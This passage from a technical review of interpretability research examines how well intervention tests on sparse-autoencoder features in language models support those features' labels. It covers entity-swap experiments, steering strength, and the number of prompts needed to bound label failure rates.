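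An intervention's effect also depends on where it is applied. In a separate experiment, Che and Li lowered refusals by 5 points when they set a "refusal" direction to zero at one layer and token, and by 45 points when they removed it at every layer and token.

A feature can have a consistent function without consistently affecting particular words. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In one task, ablating nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similar random sets left it at 93.6% on average.

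When Hoang and colleagues ablated the features one at a time across many prompts, the effects on the output were mostly scattered. A feature that helps copy a word should promote "apple" on one prompt and "river" on another, so a researcher who expected the same words each time would wrongly reject a "copying" label. Features for facts, such as a city's country, more often had structured effects, but even these rarely pushed the output in a single direction. A researcher testing a label therefore has to predict which output the feature should affect on each prompt.

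### How a wrong label can pass

Several labels can seem correct for a feature that always promotes the same word. If a feature's decoder vector directly promotes "Austin", amplifying the feature will make "Austin" more likely on almost any prompt, which fits the labels "Texas", "say a state capital" and "the first name Austin". Prompts with different answers can separate these labels. On "The largest city in Texas is", suppressing a "Texas" feature should make "Houston" less likely, whereas suppressing a "say Austin" feature should have little effect on "Houston" or even make it more likely.

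An intervention can also seem to confirm a label when it has only disrupted the model in general. If the model gives "Austin" a 95% probability, most kinds of damage will lower it, and even changing a random set of features can suppress an answer. Researchers can control for this by changing other features that are active about as often and as strongly, as Hoang and colleagues did. They should also check which answers become more likely. If a feature represents "Texas", suppressing it should make other states' capitals more likely, while general damage gives no reason to expect this.

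Very strong interventions are the hardest problem, because researchers usually respond to a false failure by increasing the strength. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Che and Li retested an SAE feature that earlier researchers had labelled as detecting unknown entities. Using the published method, they amplified the feature from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. The share of questions the model declined or said it couldn't answer rose from 33% to 79%.

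They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name, using two strengths.

| Activation of the "unknown entity" feature | Change in share of questions not answered |
|---|---|
| Near the top of its natural range | +1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| Above every value seen on unedited prompts | +12.0 points |

The rise to 79% came from changing more tokens, so the fair comparison is between 1.5 and 12. The feature had almost no effect within its natural range.

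Che and Li also swapped the feature's natural values between the familiar and unfamiliar entities in 148 pairs. The model failed to answer for 41 more unfamiliar entities than familiar ones. Installing the feature's value reproduced 12% of this difference, or about five answers, and removing it eliminated 7%, or about three. Neither result was distinguishable from zero.

The label may still describe when the feature is active, since the feature separates known from unknown entities moderately well. But the strong steering result doesn't show that the feature normally determines whether the model answers. The feature could be one small part of a larger group, or it could affect the output only at activation values it never reaches without steering.

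Features can pass these tests. A set of 147 features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, scored about 0.95 on both installation and removal. But the result depended on how Che and Li wrote the values into the model. A second method matched the requested feature values more closely but scored only 0.80 on installation. Later layers read the whole residual stream, so setting one group of feature values correctly doesn't guarantee a natural state.

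### Detecting a concept without producing it

Many features pass a test of when they are active but don't make the model talk about the concept when amplified. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two properties separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder vector most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's peak tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

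output score = P after − P before, with P = (1 − r / V) × p

where r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, and V is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that the intervention makes one of the listed tokens almost certain.

In a sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both.

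| Feature in Gemma-2 | Input score | Output score | Text when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school" repeated over and over |
| Layer 22, "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair |

The "primary" feature shows why a feature that detects a word need not make the model produce it. An early feature carries information to later layers about which word the model has just read. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified this one, the model continued as if the last word had been "primary", which "school" naturally follows. The effect fits the label "the current word is 'primary'" but not "say 'primary'".

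The scores have limits as tests of labels. A feature that detects "Texas" and directly promotes "Austin" would have an input score of zero, because its peak tokens and promoted tokens differ. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, as expected if they mainly affect other features. Measuring the next feature in the chain is therefore a better test of a mid-chain "Texas" feature than looking for a particular word in the output. The output score also uses a very large intervention, so it measures what a feature can do rather than what it normally does.

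The output score is clearly useful for choosing features to steer with. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, after removing features with low output scores, but this compares their results with the benchmark's published SAE scores. In their own runs, the filter raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

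Later work also finds that features can detect a concept well without steering the model well. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that matched a concept. Several found features that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of these steered the model reliably. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. This may be partly because dictionaries split a concept across several features, so the top-ranked ones leave out others that would help.

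### Testing both halves of a label

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested labels for thousands of SAE features and neurons in four language models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature and two random ones, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets of generated text matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

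One study compared labels based on top-activating texts with labels based on outputs. One output method used the tokens that the feature's vector directly promotes or suppresses, and another used the tokens whose scores changed most when the feature was amplified. Labels from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels from outputs usually did better on the output test, often by wide margins (up to 15 to 30%). Labels that combined the evidence generally did best on both tests.

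The input test is lenient, because a vague label can pass even if its sentences activate the feature only slightly more than the other sentences do. The output test amplifies the feature, so it has the same problem with unnatural strengths as other steering tests. But the difference between the two kinds of label is consistent enough to show that each kind of evidence misses something.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features where both labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

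One feature was active on text about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. These results suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". If it recurred in fifty graphs of business news, someone labeling it by when it was active might call it "business competition". That label would fail an intervention test, because amplifying the feature produces text about war rather than more text about business. The label "war" would pass the test but wrongly predict that the feature is active in descriptions of battles.

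## How often labelled features fail when intervened on in new prompts

No published study appears to have chosen features because they recur in the same role across attribution graphs and then tested their labels by intervening on held-out prompts, so there is no direct measure of how often such labels fail. The largest related experiment is by Birardi and Paulo, who used groups of labelled features in Gemma-2-2B to swap one entity for another. With their default settings, the swaps failed on 69% to 96% of pairs, depending on the topic. When they searched for the best settings for each pair, the failure rate fell to between 22% and 81%.

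Many swaps failed because the intervention was too strong or changed too many kinds of feature at once, so a failed swap doesn't always mean the label is wrong.

### Swapping one state for another

When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, the model normally answers "Indianapolis". In one swap, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features labelled as Indiana and its capital, and amplified those they had labelled as Minnesota and its capital in a separate graph. The model then began its answer with "St", as in "St. Paul", so the swap counted as a success.

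By default, they multiplied the original entity's features by −2 and the target's by 20. A swap counted as successful if the target answer, or a recognisable part of it, appeared in the model's short continuation. They ran swaps in both directions within each of four categories, which contained 50 states, 10 books, 12 products and 10 paintings. The experiment's 44,596 runs include controls and repeated attempts at the same swap, so they cover only 2,762 different pairs, counting each direction separately.

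The features had already passed a mild test of recurrence. Birardi and Paulo's program removed any feature whose role or name was consistent on fewer than 60% of the probe prompts, so with five probes a feature had to pass on at least three. This test checks only when a feature is active, so the swaps show how well consistent activity predicts a feature's effects.

Each entity has three kinds of feature, which in the state questions represent the city in the prompt, the state, and the capital. The default swap changes all three together. Birardi and Paulo also tried the six smaller combinations, and searched for a better intervention strength when a swap failed.

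| Topic | Pairs | Default settings | All three kinds, best strength for each pair | Best single combination for the topic, default strength | Best combination and strength for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.1% | 43.6% | 72.8% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 25.8% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 18.9% |

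The combination of features changed mattered most for books, where the prompts name a character and ask for the author. Changing the book and author features succeeded on two thirds of pairs, but also changing the character features cut this to about 6%. Birardi and Paulo attribute the drop to character features encoding what the model reads, whereas book and author features encode what it should produce. A feature could therefore be correctly labelled "Katniss" and still cause the swap to fail.

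The default strength was often too high. Successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9 times the original activation. In one set of 42 swaps to Oklahoma, 37 failed at a strength of 20 but succeeded at 5. In one of the Oklahoma swaps, the model wrote a fragment of computer code at the higher strength.

### What the best-case rates measure

The rates of 72.8%, 77.8%, 41.7% and 18.9% are based on a lenient criterion: a swap counts as a success if it worked under any of the settings tried. If each of seven settings had an independent 10% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% of the time. Trying several strengths for each setting adds more chances of a lucky success.

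How often a setting chosen in advance works is a more useful measure for judging a label. The rates for a single combination per topic come closer to this, but they are still slightly too high because each is the best of seven on the same pairs. This hardly matters for states, with 2,450 pairs. It matters more for paintings, where the best combination succeeded on only six pairs and two others succeeded on three. Choosing the settings on half of the entities and testing them on the other half would remove the problem.

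The number of pairs also makes the results look more certain than they are. Each state is the target of 49 swaps, and success depended largely on the target. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets, perhaps because the model seldom favours their capitals in the first place. The rate for books likewise depends on only ten sets of target features.

### Random and high-influence features

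Birardi and Paulo compared the labelled features with two controls. One used random features from outside the labelled groups, with as many in each layer as the labelled set had. The other ignored the labels and took the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched the labelled set's.

| Topic | Labelled features, best settings | Random features | High-influence features |
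|---|---|---|---|
| States | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For states and books, the labels clearly carry information that influence alone doesn't. The result for paintings is much weaker. The influence control covered only 56 painting pairs. The labelled features succeeded on nine of them and the high-influence features on four, a difference that could easily be chance. The product control appears to cover 90 pairs instead of the stated 132, because only 90 fits the reported counts and percentages.

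The paper's two success rates for random sets on states are inconsistent. It reports 4.6% for single sets at the default strength, but 0.7% for the best of three sets after a search for better strengths. The best of three can't do worse than their average, so one figure must be wrong or use a different scoring rule. Both are far below the 31.4% for labelled features at the default settings.

The controls also had fewer chances to succeed. Each pair had three random sets and one high-influence set, compared with seven combinations of labelled features. This can't explain the gap for random sets of state features, since seven attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at most 7% of the time.

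A much larger difference appeared when the controls had to produce a particular answer rather than just remove the original one.

| Topic | Original answer disappears, labelled | Original answer disappears, random | Target answer appears, labelled | Target answer appears, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
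| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

On three of the four topics, random features removed the original answer more often than labelled ones did. So if "Austin" disappears when a researcher suppresses a "Texas" feature, that is very weak evidence for the label. Getting the model to answer "Sacramento" instead is stronger evidence, because that is much less likely to happen by accident.

It is also harder to make the correct answer more likely by accident. On 100 questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues found that setting the feature group for the intermediate step to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely. This held whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. These results support the group labels well on those questions, but Patel and colleagues tested each group on the same prompt whose graph it came from.

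### Human labels and shuffled labels

The Dallas graph is the only one in the study with a published human annotation. Birardi and Paulo used it to compare ways of choosing the target features, with Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source.

| Dallas features amplified | Average number per attempt | States with at least one success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
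| Automatic labels | 96.5 | 40 of 49 | 30.1% |
| Human labels | 4.0 | 38 of 49 | 26.2% |
| Top 100 by influence | 100 | 6 of 49 | 12.2% |
| Human-chosen features, shuffled labels | 3.4 | 0 of 49 | 0.0% |

The automatic labels succeeded on only 30% of attempts, but for 82% of states when counting only the best attempt for each state.

The human result is more useful for judging individual labels. About four well-chosen features did almost as well as 97 chosen automatically, so at least some features have a strong effect that fits their label. When the labels were shuffled among the same features, every attempt failed, even though the shuffled version also had seven combinations to try. But the shuffled sets had less than a third as much influence as the correctly labelled ones, which may explain part of the failure.

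In an earlier version of the influence control, Birardi and Paulo let the program use the automatic labels to split the most influential features into combinations. With the top 200 features, this version succeeded for 82% of states, compared with 2% when they changed all 200 at once. The labels evidently sorted the features usefully, although the version with combinations also had more attempts.

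All 49 swaps reuse the same Dallas features, so they test one set of labels in many contexts. They can't show how often a set of labels for another state would work.

### "Kansas" and "Oculus"

In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output "Kansas is Hutchinson". Hutchinson is a city in Kansas, but the capital is Topeka. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the features in the "Kansas" group seem to represent cities in Kansas, not Topeka in particular.

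This swap counts as a failure because Kansas features, together with a question about a capital, were expected to lead to Topeka. It hardly contradicts the label "Kansas", though, since the model did move from Vermont to Kansas. At strength 20, the same pair at one point gave Topeka a score 8.3 higher than any other state capital, making it about 4,000 times as likely as the next capital. This comparison excludes Hutchinson, which isn't a capital.

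A different prompt, one that asks for the state flower, could help show whether features represent "Kansas" or "cities in Kansas". Amplifying "Kansas" features should make "sunflower" more likely, but there is no obvious reason why amplifying features for cities in Kansas would.

The swap from Windows to Oculus is a more serious problem for the label. The prompt asks who founded the company that makes Windows. Birardi and Paulo amplified 42 features labelled as the company Oculus, which should have made the model answer "Palmer", for the founder Palmer Luckey. Instead, the probability of "Rift", the name of the company's headset, was about 55%, and that of "Palmer" stayed close to zero. They conclude that the "company" features represent the product.

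Alternatively, the features may detect the word "Oculus" and have produced "Rift" much as the "primary" feature described earlier produced "school". A researcher could test this by making the same swap in a question about where the company is headquartered. If the features represent the company, the model should answer with a place, while another "Rift" would suggest that they represent the product or the word.

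Birardi and Paulo attribute both failures to features that aren't specific enough. They also describe failures caused by excessive strength, interference between kinds of features, and noise, as well as cases where the target's score collapses at lower strengths. They don't say how many misses belong to each type, so even this large experiment doesn't show how often labels are wrong. Some of the misses that remained after the search involve correctly labelled features, and some successful groups probably contain mislabelled ones.

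### Whether recurrence predicts success

In the same study, Birardi and Paulo compared recurrence with the success rate of interventions at the default settings. For each topic, they measured recurrence as the share of a graph's influence that comes from features appearing in two entities' graphs under the same supernode.

| Topic | Influence from features with a recurring role | Success, default settings | Success, best single combination |
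|---|---|---|---|
| States | 53.0% | 31.4% | 43.6% |
| Products | 42.2% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Paintings | 35.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Books | 25.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% |

At the default settings, topics with more recurrence tend to have more successful swaps, with a rank correlation of 0.8. But four topics are too few to establish a pattern, since a random order would give a correlation at least this high one time in six. The correlation also depends on the settings. With the best single combination of settings for each topic, books move from third place to first and the correlation becomes −0.2.

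Comparing individual features would be much more informative, because it could show whether features with the same role in many graphs pass more intervention tests than features that recur less often. The swaps can't show this because they change dozens of features at once. They also cover only one small model, questions that combine two facts, and new prompts that differ from the original mainly in the entity they name.

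### Changing one feature at a time

A single feature often has too little effect to make a swap work. In swaps towards Facebook, Birardi and Paulo tried amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features, at strengths from 20 to 200. None of these swaps produced Mark Zuckerberg's name, but amplifying the full set of 67 features did.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found the same thing with a different method. They edited a fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and looked for features whose role in the attribution graph changed. Changing one of these features in the unedited model rarely affected the answer much, but changing the top 5% together had a large effect. They attribute this to concepts being split across several features.

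Friedman and Song also released a tool that pools a feature's score over several phrasings of a fact, which comes close to selecting features by recurrence. They didn't evaluate the tool, but their examples show why an evaluation would be useful. Across 25 edits, a feature for French places appeared in four, all involving French facts. Another feature appeared in 12 unrelated edits, had no readable pattern in its top texts, and was active where the editing method changes the model. They suspect that this feature reflects the edit itself and advise readers to discount it.

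*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to selecting features by repeated evidence and testing them on new prompts. The researchers looked for SAE features in two Gemma 3 models that predict when the model will get a multiple-choice question wrong. Each feature needed evidence in a reasonably consistent direction from at least two datasets, and had to pass checks for dependence on the prompt's format, answer order and topic. They then changed 55 features, one at a time, on held-out questions.

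| Result of changing one feature in the question or answer options | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change in the correct answer's lead | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.19% | 0.06% |
| Correct answers spoiled | 0.16% | 0.09% |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the selected features had somewhat larger effects than random ones but almost never changed the answer. In more than 41,000 interventions, they corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct ones wrong. When the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options, the selected features were not clearly more likely than random ones to keep the same direction of effect.

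This result is discouraging for features chosen by consistent activity, but it doesn't measure how often labels fail, because the features only had to predict errors and didn't need a clear meaning. The interventions were also fairly mild, at up to four standard deviations above the feature's usual activation, so single features may have had too little effect to change most answers.

The study also shows that very common features can have large effects without being useful. Features chosen by an older method were typically active on 58% of prompts, compared with 0.13% for the selected features. Changing the older method's features at the last token of the prompt moved the correct answer's lead by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as changing the selected features, but it wasn't detectably better at correcting wrong answers.

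Consistent activity can't guarantee a consistent effect, because different combinations of contributions can produce the same score. Suppose two features always have the same activation, a, and the model's score for an answer always equals a. The first feature might contribute a and the second nothing, or the first might contribute 3a and the second −2a. The score is the same either way on every ordinary prompt, but suppressing the second feature leaves it unchanged in the first case and raises it by 2a in the second.

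Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this and test it by switching off single SAE features in four models. In one example, with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature most strongly associated with the answer had almost no effect. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 35% to 40%, which means that feature had been lowering it.

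They also compared two ways to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's score. A linear probe, fitted to how activity varies with the score, gave the right sign in 17% to 35% of the cases where there was any effect. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to a small change in the feature, gave the right sign in 91% to 97%. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature active elsewhere, so the low rate for probes doesn't mean they are worse than guessing.

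This is encouraging for attribution graphs, whose signed edges are more like gradients than activity counts. Guo and colleagues also found that sets of features chosen by gradients had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probes. But they measured the size of the effects and didn't test whether they fit a label.

A feature from an attribution graph can also pass an intervention test on one kind of prompt and have almost no effect on another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model should write "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The researchers used a fixed rule to pick features for the planned word, based on the tokens the features promote and the texts that activate them most. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. On sentences the model had got wrong,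 multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, but random features did not.

When the correct word was "a", the same interventions had almost no effect. The models already favour "a", so the planned word probably matters only when it calls for "an". A researcher who counted every unchanged answer as a failure could reject a good label because the test set contained many sentences with "a".

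### Steering rates and strength

Steering studies report both high and low success rates for single features. They mostly measure whether a feature can change the model's behaviour, which it can do even if its label is wrong.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested sets of 100 features related to refusals. At layer 20 of a 2-billion-parameter model, 88 of the 100 reached the chosen threshold for a change in behaviour. At layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, only 54 did. Strong negative steering of the features that missed the threshold still cut refusals substantially, so the 46% failure rate depends heavily on how strong an intervention the researchers allowed.

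In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), amplifying one selected feature made Qwen3-4B refuse 95% of unsafe prompts on one test set and 93% on another. The effect was strong across many prompts, but the feature was chosen for that purpose. Amplifying a random feature cut refusals to almost zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, so the intervention could disrupt the model regardless of the feature's meaning.

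In a less selective sample, drawn at random, Arad and colleagues found that about 60% of features had an output score below 0.01, which means that amplifying them barely promoted their own top tokens. Many of these were early-layer features, so the figure is a reason not to assume that a typical feature can be used to steer the model, rather than an error rate for labels.

Whether a label passes can also depend on small changes in intervention strength. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for the health effects of coffee that worked well at strength 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8. Another feature, labelled as mentions of tennis, produced text about other sports. "Sport" might be a better label, but a strong intervention could also have activated related concepts.

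Amplifying a feature can even seem to do the opposite of what its label suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a feature active on statements such as "as an AI" had the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. The label fits the texts that activate the feature, but testing only one strength would give a misleading picture of the feature's effects.

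The timing of an intervention can also matter. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to an image generator that builds each picture in four steps. Suppressing a group of features labelled "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 images, while suppressing it during the last two steps removed the cat from none. Averaging the two results would give a failure rate of 64%, even though the label seems to predict the effect fairly well at the steps where the group matters.

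Failure rates measured in one model may not hold in another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that simple statistics can partly predict which features will steer with few side effects, but that the most useful statistics vary with the model and dictionary.

### How many prompts a claim needs

Suppose a researcher tests a "Texas" feature on 30 new prompts and the label predicts the effect correctly every time. If the true failure rate is f and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

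f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A label that fails on nearly one prompt in ten still has about a 5% chance of passing tests on 30 prompts. When a label passes every test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

| Independent prompts | Upper limit on failure rate, no failures seen | Upper limit, one failure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
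| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses eight held-out prompts to check whether an effect carries over. Success on all eight would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%. A researcher would need about 300 prompts without a failure to support the claim that a label fails less than 1% of the time.

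Similar prompts provide much less support. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, 300 prompts with an average correlation of 0.1 count as about ten independent ones. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 27% instead of 1%. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so thousands of successes on questions about capitals can't rule out frequent failures in news articles.

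Researchers learn little about other features by testing one feature on many prompts. To estimate how often labels fail in general, they need a random sample of labelled features, including those that didn't make a good case study. Testing 100 features on ten prompts each would be more useful for this than testing ten features on 100 prompts each, because results for the same feature are likely to be similar.

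To find out whether recurrence helps validate labels, researchers could compare features that keep their role across many graphs with features that don't, matched for how often they are active. Suppose they test each feature on one held-out prompt, and labels pass 80% of the time in the recurring group and 60% in the other. About 80 features per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 95% and 90%, they would need more than 400 per group.
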